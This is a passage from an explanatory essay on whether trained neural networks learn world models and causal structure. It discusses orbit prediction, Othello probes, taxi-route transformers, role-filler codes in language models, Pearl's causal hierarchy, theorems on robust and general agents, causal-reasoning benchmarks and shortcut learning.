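Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in the network's design. One problem with the 7,000 bins was that the network starts with an unrelated list of numbers for each bin, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. In the original network, the best linear probe recovered the coordinates from those lists with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clusters. A network that represents positions this poorly cannot calculate distances accurately.

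The team made three changes. First, they gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, so it did not have to learn the map. With this change, small errors built up when the network used its own predictions as input, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew away. To fix this, they added random noise to the past positions during training. Finally, they shortened the context, the number of past positions the network can see, to two.

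The short context matters because of the form of Newton's laws. For small time steps Δt, the next position is approximately

next = 2 × now − previous + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. Suppose a planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), with the sun at (0, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). In the team's units the pull at distance 1 is 1, and with a time step of 0.2 it moves the planet 0.04 towards the sun, so the planet arrives at (0.980, 0.199). A network that sees only two positions can calculate the straight line very easily, so most of what it has to learn is the pull.

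With a context of two, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. With a context of 100, the R² for the force was about 0.9, but probes could now recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998. A network with a long record seems to fit an ellipse to it and continue the curve. That network had learned some of the structure, since Kepler's ellipse is a compact and accurate description of an orbit, but it had not learned Newton's account of the force.

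Some of these choices built in more physics than others. Using ordinary numbers for coordinates assumes only that nearby values stand for nearby places, which is true of most measurements. Training with noise is just as general. Limiting the context to two positions makes the stronger assumption that position and velocity are enough to determine what happens next. The researchers chose this limit because they knew that this is true of Newton's laws. It also relies on a simplification in their data, where every star had the same mass. If the masses varied, two positions would show how fast a planet was moving but not how strongly the star was pulling it. The network still had to learn from the data the direction of the pull and how it depends on distance.

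Liu and colleagues describe locality as a minimal assumption, which is fair compared with earlier systems that had much more physics built in. But an engineer who knew no physics would probably not have chosen it. The network with the long context made more accurate long-range predictions, so anyone who selected the better predictor would have chosen the network that had learned ellipses. The team tested only whether the force could be read from the network, and did not edit the network or give it a new task.

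### Othello

Experiments with the board game Othello provide better evidence that networks use the information researchers can read from them. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, without showing it a board, and found they could read the colour of each disc from its internal numbers. When they changed those numbers as if one disc had flipped, the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Neel Nanda and colleagues then showed that a linear probe is enough to read the board if it labels the discs "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the readout to seven language models trained on the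 game, with accuracy of up to 99%.

This success depends on the rules. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained the same kind of network on four versions of Othello. Two versions had a simpler placement rule, under which a disc only had to go next to one of the player's own colour, and two removed the flipping. In the table, a readout score of 1 is perfect. The editing score runs from −1, if the network's predictions still fit the old board, to +1, if they fit the edited one.

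| Version of the game | Readout score | Best editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 0.98 | +0.83 |
| Simpler placement, with flipping | 0.95 | +0.66 |
| Simpler placement, no flipping | 0.99 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | 1.00 | −0.93 |

In the last version, probes read the disc colours most accurately, but editing the network's internal representation of them works worst. Without flipping, every game fills the same checkerboard pattern in a different order, so a disc's square determines its colour. A probe can read the colours perfectly even from an untrained network. The network doesn't have to represent colour separately, and changing the numbers that indicate it does nothing useful.

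Brodjian and colleagues explain the pattern using causal states. A causal state is the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does, so a network that keeps only this summary can still predict perfectly. Under the standard rules, the summary probably has to include nearly the full board, but simpler rules allow simpler summaries. The same reasoning would apply to a network that forecasts the weather. On this account, a network that predicts well must learn as much structure as its predictions require, which may be much less than a scientist wants.

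The team tested this in a second simulated world, where a network received images of moving discs as a single row of pixels. In the new version, the network had to fix its internal state before it received the viewpoint of the next image, so the state had to be usable for every viewpoint. Editing scores rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for one method and from −0.07 to +0.42 for another. The increase disappeared when the network could access the whole history after receiving the viewpoint.

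A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the researcher may have edited the wrong place. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that a transformer builds its representation of the board over several layers while also using it, so controlling that representation may require changes at more than one layer. In the third version in the table, one method reached +0.86 after the team fitted it to a single point in the game.

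It is less clear whether what a model learns about the board carries over to new tasks. Vafa and colleagues applied their probe to Othello and found that a transformer trained on the game scored no better than an untrained one. When they fine-tuned another kind of network to write out the whole board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves, which fits the idea of a causal state. But on another of their tasks, deciding which colour had more discs on the board, training on Othello moves raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96%. Something useful about the board had clearly carried over, even if it was not a complete copy.

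### Taxi routes in Manhattan

A high rate of legal moves can be very weak evidence that a model has learned the structure of a game. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full, a program that chose columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping any record of the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use this example to argue for stricter tests, which they applied to taxi directions.

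"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" (Vafa et al., 2024) tested transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, written as lists of compass directions between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides. One transformer trained on shortest routes, and another on random routes through the same streets. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and the shortest-route transformer found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. A linear probe could identify the taxi's current intersection from that transformer's internal activations 91% of the time, and from the random-route transformer's 99% of the time.

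The stricter test compares two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Since the taxi is in the same place, the same continuations should be possible. The shortest-route network scored 0.10 out of 1 and the random-route network 0.50. The test is severe, because a single discrepancy counts as a failure, and a network counts as allowing a turn if it gives that turn a probability of just 1%. But the street map that the team reconstructed from the random-route network's directions had streets pointing in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. A map reconstructed from correct directions, with random mistakes added at the network's error rate, was much more accurate.

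To see whether this mattered in practice, the team introduced detours. Each turn the network chose had some chance of being replaced by a random legal turn that still left a route to the destination. The table gives the share of trips the networks still completed with valid directions.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
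| Trained on random routes | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The 69% figure is worse than it looks. The shortest routes averaged about 40 steps, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, roughly two-thirds of trips would have had none. A single detour therefore seems to have been enough to make most of the affected trips fail.

The random-route network did far better, even though its reconstructed map was wrong. Its training data included taxis in many places and heading in unhelpful directions, whereas shortest routes never show a taxi off course. It was also a much larger network with about 40 times as much training data, so variety may not be the whole explanation. The same study found that an Othello network trained on random games played almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Expert behaviour may be a poor source for learning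 structure because experts avoid the situations that would reveal it.

### Roles and fillers in language models

Each of these networks learned one small world. A large language model has to represent many kinds of things, and researchers rarely know what structure to look for. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) chose tasks with fairly clear structure, including arithmetic, logic, computer code and sentence grammar.

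Suppose that a language model's vector, or list of numbers, for "cats" is (2, 1) and the one for "dogs" is (1, 3). Adding the vectors gives (3, 4) for both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", so the sum does not show who is chasing whom. A role-filler code solves this by pairing each element, the filler, with a vector for its position, the role. Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Multiplying every number in a filler by every number in its role produces a small grid, and adding the grids puts the subject in the first column and the object in the second. Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become:

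| | Subject column | Object column |
|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |
| dogs chase cats | (1, 3) | (2, 1) |

The general formula is

W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where each f is a filler, each r is a role and ⊗ is the multiplication just described. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. A person looking at the final numbers would see no columns, but the pairing is still there.

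The researchers proposed a set of roles for each task and fitted the formula as closely as possible to the vectors a network produced. They then replaced the network's vectors with the formula's and let the network finish the task. They started with small networks that reversed lists of letters. A set of roles that counted positions from both ends of the list worked almost perfectly, while a set that ignored the order of the letters failed.

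They then did the same with GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI, replacing its vectors at every layer for the varying part of the input but not for the fixed instructions. Across six tasks, accuracy fell by at most about 2.4 percentage points. The formula therefore kept nearly everything in those vectors that the model needed.

The code also allowed precise edits. In the sum −2 + 3 × −4, which equals −14, the team subtracted the vector for 3 in its position and added the vector for 8 in the same position. If the edit worked, the model would answer −34, and edits of this kind worked 98% of the time. Other edits moved an adjective from one noun to another by changing its role, and the model rewrote the sentence as if it had read the altered version. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90%.

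This is strong evidence that the model uses the structure, and it counts against Fodor and Pylyshyn's premise that a network's states have no such parts. McCoy and colleagues think the parts are approximate, because a true symbol system would presumably respond correctly to every edit.

The method has limits. The researchers had to propose the roles themselves, and a successful code may contain distinctions that the model does not make. The code also describes how the input is arranged, not necessarily its subject matter. It records that 3 is one of the numbers to multiply, but not how the model multiplies them. Similarly, a model could represent "the sun attracts the earth" with every word in the right role and contain nothing that corresponds to a force.

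The code also doesn't guarantee that the model will handle new combinations. The fitted formula could predict vectors for pairings that the researchers had withheld from it, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence, but the language model's training data included plenty of sentences about scientists. In earlier experiments by other researchers, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may learn an orderly code for the combinations in its training data without extending it to others.

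### What would settle the question for large models

The experiments test different claims, and most of them leave at least one untested.

| Network | Structure | Readable? | Used? | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbits, long context | Force | Roughly | Not tested | Poorly |
| Orbits, context of two | Force | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Othello, standard rules | Board | Yes | Yes | Partly |
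| Shortest taxi routes | Location on the map | Mostly | Not tested | Poorly |
| GPT-OSS | Roles and fillers | Yes | Yes | Not tested |

Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of their force test on three large models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and 10 values of the force, and asked it to fill in the remaining force values. Most of the results were poor. But nobody told the models that the values were forces, so they may have done poorly because they failed to guess what the numbers were. Their developers have since replaced all three models.

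Testing large models is also difficult because their training data includes text about Newton's law of gravity. A correct answer about gravity could come from a textbook, so it would not show that predicting orbits leads to the law. There are theorems that sufficiently capable agents must contain world models, but they do not establish what a particular language model has learned about a particular subject.

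A better test would use an invented world whose laws appear in no text. For example, researchers could simulate discs that attract each other according to an unusual rule, and train a large model to predict their motion. Several discs should pull on each other at once, so that the model could not succeed by fitting a simple curve to each path. The researchers would then look for a representation of the force inside the model, keeping its weights fixed and using an untrained copy for comparison. If they found one, they would increase the force it represents and check that the predicted motion changed by the amount the rule requires.

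Finally, they would give the model a few examples of a new task that depends on the same force, such as judging how hard it is to pull two discs apart. During this task, they would again alter the model's internal value for the force. If its answers changed as the rule requires, the model would be using the same internal quantity for both the prediction and the new task, as supporters of statistical learning expect. If the model did well but the edit made no difference, it would probably have solved the new task in some other way. If it could predict the discs' motion but could not learn the new task, even though the force could still be read from its internal state, the critics would have a much stronger case than the orbit experiment gave them.

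## Can a system trained on data answer what-if questions?

A network that predicts orbits only has to continue a pattern it has observed. Doctors, engineers and canteen managers also need to know what will happen if they change something. Judea Pearl argues that nobody can learn this from observation alone, no matter how long the record is.

### Pearl's objection

People who have just taken a headache tablet are more likely to have a headache than people who haven't. A system that learned this pattern could predict headaches from it, but would be wrong to conclude that hiding the tablets prevents them. In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (UCLA, 2020), Pearl makes the general point that knowledge stored as conditional probabilities "does not allow for predicting the effect of actions or policies". He wants machine learning to combine data with people's models of how the data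 came about. One practical reason he gives is that when COVID-19 broke out, the data were sparse and unreliable, and quick decisions had to rest mainly on existing models of how epidemics spread.

Pearl distinguishes three levels of question.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Observation | How many people who take the tablet still have a headache an hour later? |
| Intervention | How many would still have one if a trial's organisers gave the tablet to everybody with a headache? |
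| Counterfactual | Tom took the tablet and his headache went away. Would it have gone anyway? |

In 2022 Elias Bareinboim and three colleagues gave the objection a formal basis, the causal hierarchy theorem. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) summarises part of the theorem as saying that complete knowledge of the observational probabilities is almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. Similarly, complete knowledge of interventions is almost never enough to answer every counterfactual question. "Almost never" means that exceptions exist, but a system with randomly chosen probabilities would have no chance of being one. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, including Bareinboim, 2025) adds that suitable assumptions about causes can make it possible to answer questions about interventions from observations,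 or about counterfactuals from interventions.

### Two lamps and a drug trial

Suppose two lamps, X and Y, stand in a window across the street. Each evening a timer has a 50% chance of turning X on, and Y copies X 90% of the time. Somebody who watches for years will find both lamps lit on 45% of evenings, both dark on 45%, only X lit on 5% and only Y lit on 5%. If the timer controls Y instead, and X copies Y 90% of the time, the four percentages are the same. They are also the same if neither lamp affects the other and each copies a hidden timer about 94.7% of the time.

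| Wiring | Y is lit when X happens to be lit | Y is lit after somebody fixes X on | X is lit after somebody fixes Y on |
|---|---|---|---|
| X controls Y | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Y controls X | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| A hidden timer controls both | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The record fits all three wirings equally well, so no training method can recover the last two columns from it. A network could predict Y from X as accurately as possible and still get those columns wrong. Someone with access to the lamps could determine them with just two experiments, each repeated a few dozen times.

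Experiments have a limit too, because they can't always distinguish a drug that does nothing from one that helps some patients and harms others. Let X be 1 if a patient takes the drug and 0 otherwise, let Y be 1 if the patient recovers, and let U be a fair coin toss that stands for something hidden about the patient. If Y = U, half the patients recover and the drug makes no difference. If Y = X xor U, a patient recovers when exactly one of X and U is 1. Half the patients still recover with or without the drug, but it cures those with U = 0 and harms those with U = 1, who would have recovered without it.

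In a randomised trial, half the patients recover with the drug and half recover without it, whether the true equation is Y = U or Y = X xor U. But the two equations disagree about what would have happened without the drug to a patient who took it and recovered (X = 1, Y = 1). If Y = U, then U must be 1, and the patient would have recovered anyway. If Y = X xor U, then U must be 0, and the patient would have stayed ill. A larger trial of the same kind would not help decide between these answers. The difference matters because, under the second equation, the drug would be very valuable if doctors could find a way to tell the patients it cures from those it keeps ill.

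Neither example depends on neural networks. A person watching the lamps would have the same problem, and so would a program with hand-written rules, unless its programmer had learned about the wiring some other way. The theorem limits what anyone can conclude from a given kind of evidence, so it is an objection to learning from observation alone, not a reason to prefer hand-written rules to learning.

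### Ways round the limit

One way round is to assume something about the causes. In the canteen that charges more for soup on cold days, prices and sales rose together because both depended on the weather. Suppose that the weather is the only thing that affects both the price and Ana's choice. Then the canteen can work out what would happen if it charged £4 every day by taking her behaviour at that price in each kind of weather and weighting it by how common that weather is:

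P(soup | do(£4)) = P(soup | £4, cold) × P(cold) + P(soup | £4, warm) × P(warm)

= 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Here "do(£4)" means that the canteen sets the price to £4 whatever the weather. The answer, 100 bowls in 200 days, is what Ana would actually buy, and the canteen can get it without changing any prices. But the canteen cannot confirm from its sales records that the assumption is true. The calculation would be wrong if the canteen also raised its prices on days when Ana's friends were buying soup, and she tended to copy them.

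Experiments need fewer assumptions, and their results are also data, as the neural-network pioneer Yoshua Bengio pointed out in an exchange that UCLA published with Pearl's essay. Bengio wrote that babies and chimpanzees learn about cause and effect without any formal theory, presumably from observations that include the effects of their own and others' interventions, and that "these observations are still data, just of a richer kind." Pearl answered that a baby and a chimpanzee with the same experiences would not reach the same understanding, because the baby starts with a richer inborn template for organising them. In Pearl's view, the mathematics of causal models offers such a template for any subject. Bengio agreed and said he would call such a template an inductive bias.

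This disagreement is narrower than the original one, because both sides accept that a learner needs some built-in assumptions about causes and that these assumptions can be general.

Language models can also learn about cause and effect from text about other people's experiments. Unlike the person watching the lamps, a model that has read a clinical trial report has the result of an intervention, which someone else made and recorded. Sceptics reply that such a model merely recites causal knowledge. Reciting is enough for a question that medicine has already answered, but it doesn't help with a system that nobody has studied. For such a system, the model has to reason from assumptions or run experiments, and it can run experiments if it can use other programs or control equipment.

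### Learning to experiment from somebody else's experiments

An agent that acts still has to know which experiments to run and how to interpret the results. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a system could learn this without acting during training, as a student might learn to be a scientist from a textbook of past experiments.

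Each training episode had a new system of five variables, A to E, with randomly chosen causal links. An expert program set each variable in turn and recorded what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as high as possible, and chose the intervention that would best achieve it. A transformer learned to imitate the expert's actions from these records.

In every training episode, the team made sure that D had no effect on E, even indirectly. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E, and the network had to do the experiments itself. It earned nearly the highest possible reward. Simpler strategies can also earn a fair amount, so the team compared the network's choices with four of them, including repeating whichever experiment had given the highest value and relying only on correlations. The choices matched the expert's method more closely than they matched any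 of the four. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the network also experimented correctly on combinations of variables that were missing from its training data.

The result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the network was trained on records of interventions and, in a follow-up test, failed when it could only observe a new system. It also had an unlimited supply of nearly perfect demonstrations, which few real fields can provide. Still, it learned a method for finding causes, and the method worked on a causal link it had not seen in training. This is good evidence against the claim that learned systems can only repeat causal facts from their training data.

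Lampinen and colleagues report a similar result for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. After reading a few examples with explanations, it could apply a strategy of experimentation to new cases.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt proved that an agent must have learned an approximately correct causal model of its environment if it makes nearly the best decision after every change in a large enough set of changes to that environment. "Learned" here means that somebody who saw only the agent's decisions could reconstruct the model from them. Critics of statistical learning often suspect that a system could perform well everywhere without any grasp of causes, but the proof rules this out if "everywhere" includes that set of changes.

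The lamp example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent has to bet on whether lamp Y is lit without seeing either lamp. It knows that somebody has either fixed X on, with probability p, or fixed Y off, with probability 1 − p.

- If X controls Y, then Y is lit with a probability of 0.9p. A good agent bets on "lit" once this passes 0.5, which happens at p = 5/9, or about 0.56.
- If Y controls X, then fixing X on leaves Y to the timer, and Y is lit with a probability of 0.5p. A good agent bets on "dark" for every p below 1.

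An outsider can vary p, find the value at which the bets switch, and divide 0.5 by it. The result is the probability that Y is lit after somebody fixes X on, which is 0.9 for one wiring and 0.5 for the other. The full proof uses many mixtures like this to recover all the causal links and probabilities that affect the agent's score, including links between things the agent cannot observe.

The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must make good decisions under interventions on every relevant variable, and it knows which intervention has taken place. Its decision must not change the environment, a condition that a bet or a diagnosis meets but a treatment does not. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof could work without this condition. The best decision must also depend on how the environment behaves, since otherwise an agent could do well by always making the same decision. If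 the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstructed model has errors roughly proportional to that shortfall and may lack weak causal links.

An agent that decides well after every intervention has already answered many what-if questions, but only about its own score. It is surprising that these answers determine how the other variables affect each other, so the argument assumes less of its conclusion than it may seem to.

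The theorem also supports part of Pearl's argument. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data do not determine the causal model, the agent cannot learn it and so cannot be robust. A network trained only on the record of the two lamps therefore has no way to get all the bets right. The theorem gives supporters of statistical learning only conditional encouragement. If varied training does produce a robust agent, that agent contains a causal model, even though nobody wrote one into it.

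### What a general agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use a later theorem, in *General agents contain world models*, to argue that an agent must have an internal model of its environment if it achieves a wide enough range of long goals there. For such agents, this contradicts Brooks's 1991 proposal that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model.

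Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then opening the fridge, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If p is the true probability that some action leads from one particular state to another, an outsider can estimate p from the agent's choices with an error of at most

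√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For instance, if p is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 for an agent that can handle goals of 101 steps. For goals of 10,001 steps, about a hundred times as long, the maximum error is a tenth of that, or 0.0068.

The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Imagine a robot and a stiff door that opens on 70% of pushes. The robot must push the door ten times, closing it again whenever it opens, but first it must choose a goal by stepping left or right. If it steps left, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it steps right, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. When k is 6, stepping right is better, with a 65% chance of success. When k is 7, stepping left is better, with a 62% chance. An outsider who sees a capable robot switch from right to left between these values can infer that the door opens on about seven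 pushes in ten. More pushes give a finer estimate, and the same method works for every other action and state.

This does not work for short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals they can achieve with their next action. A robot that has to open the door immediately must know that pushing works better than pulling. But pushing might be the better choice whether it works 99% of the time or 2%, so we can infer almost nothing about how the door behaves from the robot's choice. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect short-sighted agent need not have learned the probabilities.

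In a small experiment, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not strictly apply to them. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The model also contains less causal information than the one robust agents need. A robot might know that pressing a button usually leaves lamps X and Y lit, without knowing which lamp controls the other. This is enough for any goal the robot can reach by pressing buttons, but the robot could not predict what would happen to Y if an electrician disconnected X. Pursuing new goals in a familiar environment therefore takes less causal knowledge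 than coping with changes to the environment.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random. The estimate is less accurate, and the proof covers only agents that succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. This limit is needed because a robot that chose left or right by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best robot, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes also shows that goals with just two alternative sequences are enough for agents that do not randomise.

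The same article covers environments that the agent can see only partly or not at all, but Cifuentes acknowledges that these cases require little knowledge. A blindfolded robot with unlimited time could wander and press things at random, and it would eventually push the door as many times as the goal required. It would need knowledge only to choose whether its first step should be left or right. The result might not hold if robots had to act quickly. It also assumes that goals concern the true state of the world, so a robot could achieve a goal without ever knowing it had done so.

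None of these theorems shows that an existing language model is robust or general enough to meet the conditions. Researchers have to test that.

### Tests of language models

Early tests did not clearly separate reasoning from memory. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on multiple-choice questions about causes and effects, drawn from news that appeared after the models' training data. Claude 3 Opus scored under 70% on the hard set and Llama 2 7B got about half right, and all four models did clearly worse than on older published tests. Chi and colleagues concluded that the models mostly retrieved causal knowledge they had read. But the hard set also contained deliberately misleading options, so unfamiliar news may not explain the whole drop. All four models are also now old.

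Plečko and colleagues tested only the lowest level, observation. They took ten large datasets about the US population and asked models for figures such as the probability that a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana. A score of 0 meant the answers were no better than an uninformed guess, and 100 meant they were indistinguishable from the survey data. When asked for a probability directly, the best open models averaged 41 on questions with one known characteristic, such as age, and 33 on questions with several. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models on a selection of the harder questions, but still not well. Giving the whole population's average for every person would have scored 46, and if the scale had started there, every model would have scored close to zero.

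The team infers that these models' answers about interventions also deserve scepticism. This is true for precise quantities, since calculations like the one for the canteen need the observed probabilities as inputs. The inference is much weaker as a general claim, because a doctor may know what insulin does to blood sugar without knowing what share of 45-year-old women have diabetes.

A test can avoid both problems by supplying the causal mechanisms. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) gave models short computer programs in which up to ten variables affect each other, and asked what would happen after an intervention or what would have happened in a particular case. The second kind of question, a counterfactual, takes three steps. Suppose the program sets B = A + u, where u is a hidden input, and that A was 4 and B was 7. To find what B would have been if A had been 10, the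 model must infer that u was 3, change A to 10, and calculate that B would have been 13. The actual questions used logical rules instead of arithmetic, and the variables had either medical names or meaningless four-letter names that prevented models from answering from memory.

| Model | Meaningless names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training on such questions | 14.7% | 18.3% |
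| Qwen2.5-3B, after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, without this training | 25.8% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

An answer counted as correct only if the model gave the right value for every variable in the program, which helps explain why the scores are low even though the model had all the information. A model that got each of ten variables right 92% of the time, independently, would get all ten right only 43% of the time. The test therefore measures careful bookkeeping as much as an understanding of interventions, and a model that could run the program would have much less bookkeeping to do. The training result is more informative. A small model trained only on questions with meaningless names more than doubled its score on new programs with such names, and its score on medical programs also rose. Astorga and colleagues do not claim that the model had learned fully general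 causal mechanisms, and the untrained Qwen3-4B still beat it on the medical programs.

Another approach doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models answer a question, answer it again after a change, and answer it a third time after undoing the change. For example, five boxes of 12 eggs hold 60 eggs, six boxes hold 72, and going back to five should give 60 again. They tested six small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. On school arithmetic problems, most of the models were correct more often than they were consistent, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign of memorised answers. On questions about short computer programs, the models were generally more consistent than correct. Resampling until the first and last answers agreed improved accuracy on altered problems, and took about four attempts on average. The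 test is a rather loose measure of causal reasoning, because the model can see its first answer and may copy it. It can also get the middle question wrong and still return to its first answer.

### When experiments in the training data did not help

If observation is not enough, an obvious remedy is to train on more experiments. Xun (2026) tested this in *Evidence-Type Competition* with small transformers of 25.7 million parameters, trained from scratch on artificial systems of 5 to 12 variables. In every test system, a hidden cause made X and Y move in opposite directions, even though raising X raised Y. Hospital records can have the same pattern when the sickest patients get the most medicine, so that an effective drug is associated with more deaths.

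The prompt contained a few records from a new system, and the model had to predict Y if X were set to each of several values. Xun trained six models, raising the share of experimental examples in training from none to all. They got the direction of the effect right in 50%, 30%, 20%, 40%, 40% and 40% of systems. The predicted effects grew as the share rose, but on average they still pointed the wrong way.

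This is less damaging to statistical learning than it seems. The prompts contained only observations of the new system, so the models were in the position of the person watching the lamps. Experiments on other systems could have taught them what usually happens, but not how this one was wired. A second comparison is more revealing. Xun trained models entirely on experimental questions and varied the kind of records in the prompt, with these results for 50 systems:

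| Records in the prompt | Right direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and experiments | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experiments only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

When the prompt contained both observations and experiments, the model still often followed the misleading correlation, despite having experimental evidence about the system in question. Doubling the number of experiments in the prompt did not help. Deleting the observations moved the average predicted effect from slightly in the wrong direction to 56% of its true size. The model had therefore learned to use experiments, but observations in the same prompt interfered. Models with 0.93 billion parameters had the same weakness, predicting the wrong direction in 14 of 44 systems with mixed records and 3 of 50 with experiments only.

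The 41 correct answers in the last row are weaker evidence than they seem, because every true effect in training and in this test was positive. A model could do well by always predicting that Y would rise. When Xun tried the same model on 27 textbook systems with negative effects, it predicted the wrong direction in 24. After retraining with effects in both directions, the model could infer the direction from experiments on systems like those in its training data, but it still tended to predict a rise on the textbook systems.

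These tiny models were trained only on columns of numbers, so the results may not carry over to a large language model trained on thousands of textbooks that discuss hidden causes. But the mistake is easy to check for. Someone could give a current model a hospital's records and a small randomised trial that contradicts them, and see which it follows.

### What would settle the matter

A more decisive test would use invented systems like the lamps, with effects in both directions, that no text describes. The model would first receive only observations and be asked how often Y would be lit after somebody fixed X on. The correct answer would be that the observations are consistent with both 90% and 50%. A model that confidently answered 90% would be making the mistake Pearl warns about.

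Next, the model would choose its own experiments and predict the results of interventions it had not tried. Researchers could also offer it bets like those in Richens and Everitt's proof and infer its conclusions from its choices instead of its explanations. The last questions would be about particular cases, like the patient who took the drug and recovered. If the model had only trial results, the correct answer would be that they do not settle the question. Once it had the equation, it should work out the answer.

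The test should cover the strongest current models, with and without the ability to run code, because a model that reasons well about causes may still lose track of ten variables. A model that passed every part would have overcome Pearl's objection in the only way his argument allows, by finding the evidence it lacked and recognising when it had none.

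## Do learned systems hold up outside their training data?

A system can find the right causes in one set of conditions and still go wrong in another. The sample-size formula for spam filters applies only to messages from the same distribution as the examples, and the theorem on robust agents applies only to agents that already cope with change. Neither predicts how an actual network will behave on cases missing from its training data.

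Cases outside the training data can differ from it in at least three ways. Suppose an app that predicts commute times has records of rainy days and of days with roadworks, but none of days with both. A rainy day with roadworks is then a new combination of familiar conditions. A record blizzard is outside the range of weather in the records. If the city makes the main road one-way, the relationship between departure time and travel time changes. The app might predict accurately on a rainy day with roadworks but fail in the blizzard, so a single verdict on how it handles "unfamiliar cases" would not be much use.

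### Shortcuts and underspecification

Robert Geirhos and colleagues describe one common cause of failure in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A shortcut is a rule that works on the usual test data but fails in conditions where the intended rule would still work. One of their examples is a network that John Zech and colleagues trained in 2018 to detect pneumonia, using chest X-rays from two hospitals. About 34% of scans from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. The network could identify the hospital almost perfectly, partly from a metal marker that staff placed in the corner of the image.

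The hospital a scan came from was a strong clue to whether it showed pneumonia. Ranking the scans by hospital alone would place a scan with pneumonia above one without it 86% of the time, counting ties as half. The network scored 93% on new scans from the same two hospitals, but only about 82% on scans from a third, where knowing the hospital no longer helped. According to *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), networks tend to learn whichever features are easiest, as long as those are enough to classify the examples correctly. Collecting more scans from the same two hospitals would not have helped, because they would have contained the same clue.

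A second cause is underspecification, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examine in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. Their simplest example is an epidemic. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose patients are infectious for 5 days and infect 0.3 people a day, or 1.5 in all. Or suppose they are infectious for 10 days and infect 0.2 people a day, or 2 in all. Either way, cases grow by about 10% a day at first, so the early counts fit both possibilities equally well. But the standard epidemic equations predict that the 5-day illness will eventually infect 58% of the population and the 10-day illness 80%.

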